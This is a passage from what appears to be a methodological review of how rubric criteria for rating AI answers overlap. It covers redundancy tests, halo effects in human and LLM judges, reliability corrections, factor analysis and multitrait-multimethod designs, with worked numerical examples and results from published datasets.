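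The case for counting truth under both helpfulness and honesty is much weaker if truth matters only because it helps the user decide. The value of a good decision already includes the value of the accurate information behind it. Helpfulness already rewards the decision, so a separate honesty criterion would count the value of that information again.

Answers that score differently on helpfulness and honesty help to show what each criterion adds. "I don't know" can be completely honest but of little use, while a lucky guess presented as established fact can be useful but dishonest about the model's confidence. Such answers are a reason to keep both criteria, even if they are rare enough in a dataset that the correlation stays high. If the definitions require the same marks for helpfulness and honesty even for these answers, the second criterion adds no information.

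A definition of helpfulness can easily include honesty. *Many Voices, One Reward* has a language model write rubric items in five roles. Under the instructions for the "user" role, confident nonsense is worse than an honest "I'm not sure", because the user suffers the consequences of a mistake. The "domain expert" role also favors answers that state what they depend on, and the "linguist" role considers whether hedging is appropriate.

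All three roles could therefore produce an item that rewards the same honest sentence. Their reasons differ, but those reasons don't always correspond to separate benefits. To justify three separate rewards, the designer would need to explain what benefit the expert's item covers that the user's item does not.

### Tests for redundant criteria

Aich and colleagues give two tests for redundancy in rubrics. The main one is whether a second criterion adds a "genuinely different evaluation signal" or only rewards the same property again. The other is to consider what would happen if a criterion were removed. The criterion is redundant if removing it would change only the distribution of points and not what the rubric evaluates, for example because another criterion completely covers it.

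A rubric in *Many Voices, One Reward* gives an example. The user wants an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ, which is far too much for one answer. One item rewards acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and setting limits. Another rewards acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. Each is worth 3 of the rubric's 25 points.

An answer that satisfies the first item will almost certainly satisfy the second. The second item therefore fails both tests, and removing it would change little except the points. Acknowledging the problem is worth 24% of the points with both items, but would be worth 3 out of 22, or 14%, with only the first.

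Anyone applying the tests has to consider what the criteria mean and what answers are possible, because a sample of scores alone could give the wrong result. In the power station example, removing soot would keep the predictable information but change what the town evaluates. Two rubric items may also get identical marks only because the sample contains no answer that would separate them.

Aich and colleagues also warn against treating a prerequisite as redundant. Code must compile before it can pass its tests, so the two results will be correlated, but code can compile and still do the wrong thing. The same applies to an output that must be valid JSON, a standard data format, before it can contain the required fields. They keep separate items for whether an answer has citations and whether the citations support its claims.

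These exceptions are sensible, but two criteria can pass the redundancy tests and still have the wrong combined weight. If compiling and passing the tests are worth one point each, code that doesn't compile gets 0, code that compiles but fails the tests gets 1, and working code gets 2. The compiling criterion adds information because it distinguishes the first two cases. A decision analyst might still object that compiling has no value to a user whose program doesn't work, so half marks are too generous.

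### Is repetition a sign of importance?

One argument for leaving similar criteria in a rubric is that if several people independently ask for the same thing, it is probably important. *Many Voices, One Reward* keeps paraphrases partly for this reason, and partly because a language model asked to merge criteria may introduce its own biases when deciding which ones are similar.

An experiment in the paper gives the argument some support. When a language model merged overlapping criteria and removed conflicting ones, the resulting rubrics were worse at identifying the better answer. Across five models, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points on the RewardBench-2 benchmark and by 8 to 14.6 points on JudgeBench.

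These are large losses, but they don't show that repetition itself was useful. The model removed conflicting criteria as well as merging similar ones, and it may have discarded distinctions that mattered. The five "authors" were also one language model following five sets of instructions. If that model tends to ask for caveats, it can do so in several roles, so agreement between the roles is weaker evidence than agreement between five people.

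Another comparison suggests that covering different concerns helped more than repeating the same ones. With the smallest model tested, rubrics from a single general evaluator were 40.3% accurate on RewardBench-2. Combining five such rubrics raised accuracy to 43.9%, while combining rubrics from the five roles raised it to 51.2%.

Agreement between people isn't always a sign of importance either. A subject can appear many times in a list of objectives because it is easy to subdivide or has determined supporters. Marttunen and colleagues explain that these lists grow partly because specialists describe their own fields in great detail, and because people add objectives that favour the option they already prefer. They also describe a "splitting bias", in which dividing an objective into parts increases its total weight without adding information.

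When agreement is informative, a designer can record it without repeating the criterion. Aich and colleagues use the content validity ratio, which is 1 if all five members of a panel consider a criterion essential, 0.6 if four do and 0.2 if three do. Their panel has the same problem with independence because it consists of personas generated by a language model, but a panel of human experts could use the same measure.

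A better experiment would merge only paraphrases and give each merged item the combined weight of the originals. If accuracy stayed the same, the repetition would have been acting as extra weight, which the designer could state explicitly in the rubric.

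## How can overlap and halo be detected?

A table of ratings is enough to calculate how closely the criteria correlate. Finding out why they correlate is harder and usually requires a second rater or deliberately edited answers.

### Correlations and unreliable ratings

The first thing to calculate is the correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of criteria. In the running example, the correlation is 0.9 between helpfulness and honesty and 0 for the other two pairs.

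Random error pulls correlations towards zero, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.9. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that is not random error. Researchers estimate it by having the same answers rated twice or by comparing different raters, and then apply a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first rating × reliability of the second)

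If both ratings have a reliability of 0.92, the corrected correlation is 0.9/0.92, or about 0.98. Helpfulness would then predict all but about 4% of the true variance in honesty.

The correction can be large when ratings are unreliable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and had 151 people rate the answers the models wrote. Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.40 with the human ratings. Because the reliability of those ratings was only 0.31, the correction raised the correlation to 0.71. But the 95% confidence interval for the original figure ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction does not reduce that uncertainty.

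Spearman's formula also assumes that errors on the two criteria are independent, but a halo effect makes them correlated. Suppose a general impression accounts for half the variance of each rating and the true correlation is 0.8. The observed correlation is then 0.9, as in the previous section. If the same rater scores the answers again with the same impressions, the ratings look perfectly reliable, so the correction leaves the correlation at 0.9.

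If a second rater scores the same responses and has impressions unrelated to the first rater's, the two raters' scores on each criterion correlate at 0.5. The "corrected" correlation is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. In a large sample, a result far above 1 is a sign that the ratings on the two criteria share errors.

### How many dimensions do the criteria have?

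Principal component analysis replaces the criteria with uncorrelated combinations of them, starting with the one that varies most. The variance of each combination is called its eigenvalue. The running example has three:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness plus honesty | 1.9 | 63.3% |
| Harmlessness | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| Helpfulness minus honesty | 0.1 | 3.3% |

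One way to summarise the eigenvalues is the effective number of dimensions:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

Here the measure is 3² / (1.9² + 1² + 0.1²) = 9/4.62, or about 1.95. It would be 3 if the three criteria were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical. It isn't an exact count of separate qualities, because it also falls when some dimensions are larger than others. If only helpfulness and honesty were identical, two separate qualities would remain, but the measure would be 1.8.

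The smallest component is easy to overinterpret because much of it may be random error. It contains every difference between the helpfulness and honesty scores, such as when an answer is honest but not very useful. If each rating has a reliability of 0.92, random error accounts for 0.08 of the component's variance of 0.1, so only a fifth of the variance reflects real differences between the two criteria.

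Factor analysis is a related method that tries to explain the correlations by unobserved factors. With one factor F, each score is:

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

Here λᵢ is the score's loading on the factor, as in the earlier model of a general impression, and eᵢ is the part of the score not shared with the others. A principal component includes some of that unshared part, while a factor leaves it out. In the running example, helpfulness and honesty each have a correlation of 0.97 with the first component. If they depend equally on a common factor, each has a loading of 0.95 on that factor.

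The equal loadings are an assumption, since loadings of 1 and 0.9 would produce the same correlation. Estimating a factor's loadings from the data generally requires at least three scores. UltraFeedback has only four criteria, too few to estimate two factors without further assumptions.

Parallel analysis helps choose the number of factors. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and keeps only factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those of the random tables. In the running example, the first eigenvalue, 1.9, is well above the random ones. The second, 1.0, is about what random scores would give, because harmlessness is uncorrelated with the other criteria. Parallel analysis might therefore keep only the first factor, and a designer who scored answers on that factor alone would leave out harmlessness.

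Parallel analysis can find too many factors in large questionnaires. It suggested 19 factors for the 240 agree-or-disagree items that Contreras analysed, but most of these factors were small and apparently due to the method of measurement. Contreras settled on five after considering how well different solutions fitted the data, whether they made sense and whether they reappeared in the second half of the data.

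Contreras then kept only items with a loading of at least 0.40 on their main factor and cross-loadings (loadings on the other factors) all below 0.30. Only 100 of the 240 items met both conditions. In a rubric, an item with a large loading on both a helpfulness factor and an honesty factor may give credit for both qualities.

### A general factor beside specific ones

Criteria can have something in common and still measure different things. A bifactor model allows for this by giving each item a loading on a general factor, which affects every item, and another on a specific factor, which affects only one group of items.

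Suppose three items measure helpfulness and three measure honesty. Each loads 0.8 on the general factor and 0.4 on the specific factor for its group, and all the factors are uncorrelated. Two items in the same group then have a correlation of 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, while items from different groups have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64. The variance of the total scores divides up like this:

| Source of variance | Sum of all six items | Sum of the three helpfulness items |
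|---|---|---|
| General factor | 85% | 74% |
| Specific factors | 11% | 18% |
| Individual items | 4% | 8% |

A helpfulness score made from these items would mostly measure the general factor, and less than a fifth of its variance would be specific to helpfulness. The model fits equally well whether the general factor is real quality or the rater's general impression.

### Cronbach's alpha and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio

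Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of k items vary together:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is 0.93 for the six items above, which many researchers would regard as excellent, but a high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure one thing. Suppose five items about accuracy correlate at 0.7 with each other, five items about tone do too, and the accuracy items are uncorrelated with the tone items. Alpha for all ten is still 0.82.

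Alpha also rises with the number of items. Thirty items that correlate at only 0.1 have an alpha of 0.77. In the earlier example, a weak general impression contributed the same 77% to a composite of 30 ratings, because the formula is the same. The consistency that alpha measures may therefore come entirely from a halo effect.

A high alpha also does not show that the items measure what their author intended. Alpha was at least 0.93 on all five scales that Contreras built from the models' descriptions of themselves, but the average correlation between those descriptions and human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09.

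The heterotrait-monotrait ratio is a better check on whether two groups of items measure different things, which psychologists call discriminant validity. It divides the average correlation between items from different groups by the average correlation between items in the same group (the geometric mean of the two groups' averages, if they differ). In the six-item example it is 0.64/0.80 = 0.8. A ratio close to 1 means that helpfulness items correlate about as strongly with honesty items as with each other, and researchers often treat values above 0.85 or 0.9 as a warning.

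Calculating the ratio requires several items for each criterion, but UltraFeedback gives each answer only one helpfulness score and one honesty score. The ratio also can't identify a halo effect, because if one rater scores all the items, a general impression raises the correlations both within and between criteria and pushes the ratio towards 1.

### Two criteria, two raters

With a second rater, researchers can separate some halo effects from true correlation. The standard design is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. It contains the correlations between several qualities, each measured by several methods, which can be different raters.

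In this invented matrix, raters A and B score the same answers for helpfulness and honesty. As before, the true correlation is 0.8, and half the variance of each rating comes from a general impression. The two raters' impressions are independent.

| | A: helpfulness | A: honesty | B: helpfulness | B: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpfulness | 1 | | | |
| A: honesty | 0.9 | 1 | | |
| B: helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | |
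| B: honesty | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, summarises Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a matrix. Measurements of the same quality by different methods should correlate well, and more highly than measurements of different qualities, whether by the same method or different ones.

The invented ratings pass one of these comparisons and fail the other. Rater A's helpfulness scores correlate slightly more with rater B's helpfulness scores (0.5) than with B's honesty scores (0.4). But the correlation between each rater's own helpfulness and honesty scores is much higher, at 0.9, which means the scores depend more on the rater than on the criterion.

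The matrix also gives an estimate of the true correlation between the criteria. Dividing the correlation between different raters on different criteria (0.4) by the correlation between different raters on the same criterion (0.5) gives 0.8, the correct answer. Subtracting the same 0.4 from the correlation between one rater's scores on different criteria (0.9) gives 0.5, the impression's share of each rating.

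Now suppose there is no halo effect, each rating has a reliability of 0.92, and the true correlation between helpfulness and honesty is about 0.98. A single rater's scores for the two criteria would still correlate at 0.9, and so would A's helpfulness scores and B's honesty scores. The two raters' scores on the same criterion would correlate at 0.92. This matrix shows no halo effect, but helpfulness and honesty are still almost impossible to tell apart in these answers.

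These estimates depend on the raters' errors being independent. If the same feature of an answer impresses both A and B, it raises the correlations between raters as well, and the halo looks like true correlation. Eckes and Jin call this a "common rater halo effect". Two LLM judges with similar training may be especially prone to it, so a human and an LLM judge could make a better pair.

A simpler design is to assign each criterion to a different rater. Eckes and Jin cite a study by Lai and colleagues (2015) that compared this with the usual design, in which each rater scores every criterion, and found signs of less halo with separate raters. The drawback is the cost of hiring more raters.

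A developer using an LLM judge can send a separate request for each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran its judges both with one criterion per request and with the whole rubric at once. A large drop in the correlation between scores under separate requests would suggest that seeing the criteria together had encouraged a halo. But a halo could still be present if the correlation doesn't change, because the same model may form the same impression each time it reads the answer.

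### What remains after quality and severity

Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate the quality of each answer, the strictness of each rater and the difficulty of each criterion together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this version to ratings of summaries:

log(probability of rating c + 1 / probability of rating c) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, and δ is higher for criteria where high marks are harder to get. The threshold τ reflects how hard it is to move from rating c to the next rating up.

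For example, if θ is 2, ρ and δ are both 0.5, and τ is 0, the right-hand side is 1, so the higher of the two ratings is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower. If the rater were one unit stricter, the two ratings would be equally likely.

The fitted model predicts each rating, and the residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one. If a rater gives an answer unexpectedly high marks for both helpfulness and honesty, both residuals are positive. When this happens often, the residuals correlate across criteria, which suggests a halo effect. Differences in raters' strictness don't produce this correlation, because the model already accounts for them.

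*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used the average correlation between residuals to measure halo in essay scoring. The result depended heavily on which raters were in the model. The same trained human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only humans, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included LLM judges.

A likely reason is that the model has to estimate quality from the ratings themselves. With only two human raters, an impression that raises all of one rater's scores also raises the estimated quality of the essay, which hides part of the halo. With many LLM judges in the model, the same impression stands out as a departure from the majority, although the majority may be wrong. Sunkavalli concluded that residual halo can't be meaningfully compared between studies that use different tests or different groups of raters.

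Correlated residuals can also come from the answers, because the model assumes that a single quality underlies every criterion. If some answers are better on helpfulness and honesty than on everything else, even a perfectly accurate rater's residuals on those two criteria will correlate.

The model that Eckes and Jin used on a writing exam, described in the previous section, instead classifies raters by whether they treat all criteria as equally difficult. In simulations by its developers, Jin and Chiu, it classified more than 99% of raters correctly.

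The model works less well when criteria have similar difficulties, because careful raters' scores then look much like those of raters with a halo effect. Most of the exam's criteria had similar difficulties, which Eckes and Jin suggest as one reason for their weak results. The HelpSteer2 ratings might suit the model better in this respect, since high marks are much easier to get for coherence than for helpfulness.

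### Rubric verdicts that repeat each other

Yazdani and colleagues used a similar check for their finding, described earlier, that similarly worded rubric items are sometimes redundant. For each prompt, they fitted a model to the yes-or-no verdicts on 48 answers. In this model, the chance that an answer satisfies an item depends on the answer's overall quality, the item's difficulty and the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones.

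To test whether two rubric items overlap, they estimated each answer's quality from all the other items and used that estimate to predict the verdicts on the pair. They then calculated the correlation between the prediction errors. If two items check the same fact, an answer that unexpectedly satisfies one will usually satisfy the other, so the errors will be positively correlated.

Such correlations can also appear by chance, especially with only 48 answers. For each prompt, Yazdani and colleagues therefore simulated ten sets of verdicts in which the items had nothing in common except quality. They flagged a real pair as redundant only if its correlation was positive and larger in magnitude than 95% of the simulated ones.

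| Dataset | Dependence between verdicts explained by quality | Similarly worded pairs flagged as redundant | Flagged in simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 72.8% | 23.5% | 11.6% |
| Science | 76.4% | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| RaR Science | 75.4% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| RubricBench | 85.3% | 16.4% | 10.7% |

The first column uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one verdict helps predict another. Overall quality explained most of this shared information. Among pairs with the least similar wording, only 3.1% to 4.2% were redundant, about the same as in the simulated data. This makes it more likely that the extra redundancy in the similarly worded pairs comes from what the items mean.

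The average correlation between verdicts on two items was already low, between 0.04 and 0.12, compared with 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2. The figures aren't directly comparable, because yes-or-no verdicts tend to correlate less than graded scores and because Yazdani and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt.

The method can't rule out a halo effect across the whole rubric. If the judge's general impression affects every verdict, the model's estimate of quality includes that impression. A strong halo effect could therefore make quality appear to explain nearly everything.

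### Changing one quality at a time

An experiment gives more direct evidence of cause. A researcher can change one quality of an answer and have raters score both versions. Suppose that adding an invented citation lowers the average honesty score by 1.5 points and the average coherence score by 0.6. If the answer is just as easy to follow as before, the 0.6-point drop in coherence is a halo effect.

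The researcher has to decide in advance which scores should change. If the guidelines define helpfulness partly by accuracy, an invented citation should lower the helpfulness score as well as the honesty score, because the definitions overlap. The experiment can therefore distinguish a halo effect from overlapping definitions, provided that careful readers agree on what the definitions require.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used small edits to test how seven LLM judges assess whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some edits changed the claim itself, for example by removing a hedge or applying a result to a wider population. Others changed only the format, the order of clauses or the level of formality.

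At a matched setting, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should have. Both figures are necessary, since a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Similarly, a coherence score that stays the same after a false claim is added is evidence against halo only if the score falls when the paragraphs are scrambled.

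Chen and colleagues had three people, rather than another language model, decide which edits should matter. These annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which version was the edit. The team used a type of edit only if the annotators agreed with each other at least 75% of the time.

Both types of edit meant to change only length failed this test, with 69% agreement for padding and 40% for added elaboration. One problem was that the language model writing the edits had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but imply that a claim is well established. For 67% of the edits in a first batch of 46, a majority of annotators thought the strength of the claim had changed.

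An automatic filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but agreement didn't improve. One annotator still thought that adding a description of something already named changed the claim, and the other two almost never did. It may be impossible to lengthen an answer without changing something else that a reasonable person would notice. This matters for any experiment on whether raters reward length for its own sake.

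The study tested only one criterion, so it measured whether judges notice a change, but not whether their reaction affects scores on other criteria. Scoring the same pairs on a second criterion would directly test for halo. This would cost little with an LLM judge, but the human checks would still take time.

### Samples that give misleading results

Correlations between model averages are often too uncertain to be useful because there are few models. UltraFeedback has 17. If two criteria correlated at 0.7 across those 17 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.88. With seven models, it would run from about −0.11 to 0.95. Even these intervals are too narrow if several models come from the same developer and share training data.

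Contreras also built a multitrait-multimethod matrix comparing five new scales with five traits from a human personality test. The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, but none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With 25 models, the matrix had almost no power to detect individual relationships. Contreras estimated that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

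Correlations also shrink when the sample covers a narrow range. In the running example, suppose a researcher keeps only fairly helpful answers, which halves the standard deviation of helpfulness. The correlation with honesty would fall from 0.9 to about 0.72, assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter. The criteria would look more distinct even though the definitions and raters were the same. Comparing only the best models can have the same effect.

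Ceiling effects cause a similar problem. If nearly every answer gets full marks for coherence, the scores can't show which of those answers are more coherent. Judges can also create a ceiling or floor by using only part of the scale. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, note that one model may use all five points of a scale while another effectively uses three.

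When two items are scored yes or no, unequal pass rates limit how strongly they can correlate. Suppose 90% of answers satisfy an easy item, 50% satisfy a harder one, and every answer that satisfies the harder item also satisfies the easy one. The correlation is only 0.33, the highest possible with those pass rates. Two items can therefore have a low correlation even when they overlap completely in one direction, as when all code that passes its tests also compiles.

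Pooling answers to different prompts can make unrelated criteria look similar, because answers to easy prompts tend to score higher on everything than answers to hard ones. If the prompt accounts for half the variance in both helpfulness and honesty, and affects both equally, the pooled correlation is 0.5 even if the two are unrelated among answers to any one prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average on each criterion from its scores removes this effect. This correction is particularly important for training methods such as GRPO, which compare answers to the same prompt.

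Finally, some statistics that seem to measure the judge mostly reflect the answers it scored. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers for ten claims each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On 180 answers, the KR-20 coefficient, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable.

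Zhu then simulated a judge with the same error rate, 4.72%, and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Errors can even raise KR-20 if they cluster. If Haiku's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47, but they tended to occur together in the same answers and questions, which raised it to 0.52. A halo effect could raise KR-20 in the same way, by pushing several verdicts on an answer in one direction.

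Choi and colleagues use a different measure, marginal reliability, which divides the variance in estimated quality by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They treat values below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this measure also depends on the sample. If the variance is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.25, reliability is 0.8. On a set of more similar answers with a variance of 0.4, the same uncertainty would give a reliability of 0.62, which is below the 0.7 cutoff.

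Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient alongside the same coefficient computed from the correct verdicts, and including the judge's error rates. The judge, Haiku, accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. These error rates show that Haiku was too lenient, which can't be inferred from a KR-20 of 0.52.

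## How far do raters mix the criteria, and does rating them separately help?

For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate 37,120 AI answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, HelpSteer2, uses the same five criteria. In both datasets, people who found an answer helpful nearly always found it correct too.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
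|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The overlap is even greater than the HelpSteer column suggests. Wang and colleagues report that the other four criteria together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 0.8525², or 72.7%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing to the variance explained. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, so to add this little it must correlate with correctness at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

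### Why people's ratings overlap

The most obvious explanation for the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness is that their meanings overlap. HelpSteer defines a correct answer as one that includes all the pertinent facts and has no errors, and an answer that fails this test is rarely much help. The overlap is greater in HelpSteer2, which defines helpfulness as overall quality.

Differences in ability between models can't explain the 0.85 in HelpSteer, because one model wrote all the answers. They may contribute to the 0.94 in HelpSteer2, where the answers came from models of very different sizes and, in 5.9% of cases, from people. In both datasets, some prompts are also harder than others, which would lower both scores together.

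A halo effect that affected every criterion equally would have to be weak, because it would also raise the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, which is only 0.18 in HelpSteer2. Under the earlier model, a general impression could then account for at most 18% of each rating, unless the true correlation between the two is negative. But calling a response "complex" isn't clearly praise, so a good impression might raise the ratings for helpfulness and correctness without affecting complexity.

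Agreement between raters is better evidence that the two ratings share errors. After filtering, pairs of HelpSteer2 annotators agreed at about 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If this figure approximates the reliability of one person's rating, an average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. With independent errors, the two averages could then correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, but they correlate at 0.94.

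That gap is small, but HelpSteer's is larger. Each HelpSteer answer had only one rater. Even if those raters were as reliable as the filtered HelpSteer2 annotators, the limit would be 0.79, but the actual correlation is 0.85. The HelpSteer raters were probably less reliable. In the first batches of HelpSteer2, before Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and removed raters who often disagreed with others, agreement was only about 0.47.

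Raters who misjudged an answer's correctness tended to misjudge its helpfulness in the same direction. This could be a halo effect. It could also happen when a rater mistakes a true statement for a false one and then follows the guidelines, which justify lower marks on both criteria.

### Why the correlations changed between the datasets

Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a stronger predictor of helpfulness because nearly all the HelpSteer2 answers were coherent, which left factual accuracy as the main difference between them. But averaging could produce the same rise without any change in the answers. Suppose that helpfulness and correctness are one quality, that each person's two ratings still correlate at 0.85, and that different people agree at 0.79. The correlation between averages of three ratings is then:

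(0.85 + 2 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.94

The wider spread of helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 would also tend to raise the correlation.

The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, but a narrower spread of coherence scores could explain about half of that fall. Their standard deviation dropped from 0.77 to 0.65, which would reduce the correlation to about 0.57 if the relationship were linear and the scatter even. Coherence ratings are also fairly unreliable. Agreement between annotators was only 0.43, and correcting for random error would raise the correlation of 0.50 to about 0.62.

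People don't mix every criterion. In the OpenAssistant dataset, volunteers' ratings of quality correlated at only 0.34 with ratings of creativity and at −0.10 with ratings of humour.

### Language models that score summaries

LLM judges can mix criteria that people distinguish. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) used SummEval, a set of 1,600 expert-rated, machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. They had GPT-4 score each summary for coherence, consistency (factual agreement with the article), fluency and relevance in a single reply. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, while the experts' correlated at 0.315.

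The experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 for consistency, and this ceiling effect may have lowered the human figure. Even so, 0.979 would be high for two raters' scores of the same quality, and readability and accuracy are different qualities, since a readable summary can get the story wrong.

Stureborg and colleagues attribute the overlap to anchoring. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so each score can influence the later ones. They tested this with the older GPT-3.5 by changing the position of coherence in the list of criteria. The model's rank correlation with the experts' coherence scores was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. Earlier scores seem to reduce accuracy only modestly, and the experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-4's 0.979 comes from anchoring.

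Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because judges also mix criteria when they score one at a time. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) damaged each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular criterion, and measured how far GPT-3.5's scores fell on 11 criteria. To check their expectations about which scores should fall, they recruited 40 annotators, whose judgements matched those expectations in 94.4% of cases when the definitions were detailed.

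| Damage | Target criterion | Fall in target score | Fall in coherence | Fall in informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| A fact that contradicts the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.91 | 2.52 |
| Invented details | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Contradicting the source also lowered the score for grammaticality by 2.78 points, although the grammar was fine. This is direct evidence of a halo effect, because the definitions gave the judge no reason to deduct those points. Invented details had much less effect on other scores. Both changes make a text less truthful, so the size of the halo in an honesty rating may depend on the kind of falsehood and on whether the judge can check it against a source.

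GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting damage but worse at limiting its score changes to the right criterion. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate text, was the worst at both.

Hu and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the judge to consider only the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. They also tried having it list relevant problems before scoring, check its evaluation for lapses, or read the definitions of the other criteria. Each helped to some extent, but none made a significant difference overall. The same oversensitivity appeared even when they gave the judge no criterion, which suggests that it applies a default standard of good text whatever criterion it is given.

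### Five criteria and a verdict on Arena-Hard

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for the same problem in comparisons of chatbots, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. Four LLM judges compared each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. In a single reply, each judge gave a preference on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how to weight these criteria for the question, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers converted each preference to a score from 1 to 5.

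Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. The instructions told the judges not to mix criteria, but also encouraged some overlap by saying that short answers typically score higher on correctness and, separately, on conciseness.

Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores, using a weighted sum and a more flexible formula that allowed for curves and interactions. Even the better of the two left much of the variance in the verdicts unexplained.

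| Judge | Variance in the verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

It may seem odd that the criteria can be nearly interchangeable while the verdict departs from all of them. But criteria that repeat each other contain little more information than one criterion does. If k criteria correlate at ρ with each other and each correlates at r with the verdict, together they explain this share of its variance:

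kr² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If five criteria each correlate at 0.4 with the verdict and are uncorrelated with each other, together they explain 80% of its variance. If they correlate at 0.93 with each other, they explain only 17%. The remaining variance can come from random variation or from qualities that the rubric doesn't mention.

Changing the weights from one question to the next is a less convincing explanation, even though the instructions call for it. If an answer gets nearly the same score on all five criteria, any set of weights gives nearly the same total, so changing the weights can matter only if the same answer often gets different scores on different criteria.

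A single answer's scores on different criteria may well disagree, even though Feuer and colleagues report correlations above 0.93. They don't state whether they calculated these correlations across single answers or across models' average scores. If they used model averages, the correlations across single answers could be much lower.

Their reliability figures are also consistent with this. Cronbach's alpha, treating each question as an item, was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style. With 500 questions, an alpha of 0.90 requires an average correlation between questions of only 0.018. A judge's score on one question could therefore be mostly noise even though the averages over 500 questions are stable.

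Failed replies are another possible source of noise, because the researchers recorded no preference when they could not extract a score. This happened in 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's judgements without reasoning, but in only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Failed replies don't explain the result for QwQ, because its unexplained variance was about 60% with two groups of models, even though it failed 5.2% of the time with one and 0.8% with the other.

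When the researchers converted the judgements into Elo-style ratings, which give each model one number, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. They argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Averaging many judgements also raises this figure by cancelling random error, and so does having only 10 to 12 models in each group. With 11 models, five unrelated predictors would explain about half the variance by chance.

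### The essay-scoring audit

Sunkavalli compared halo in people and LLM judges more carefully, fixing the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection and publishing them with the results. Twelve LLM judges from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five writing competencies. The judges gave all five scores in one reply.

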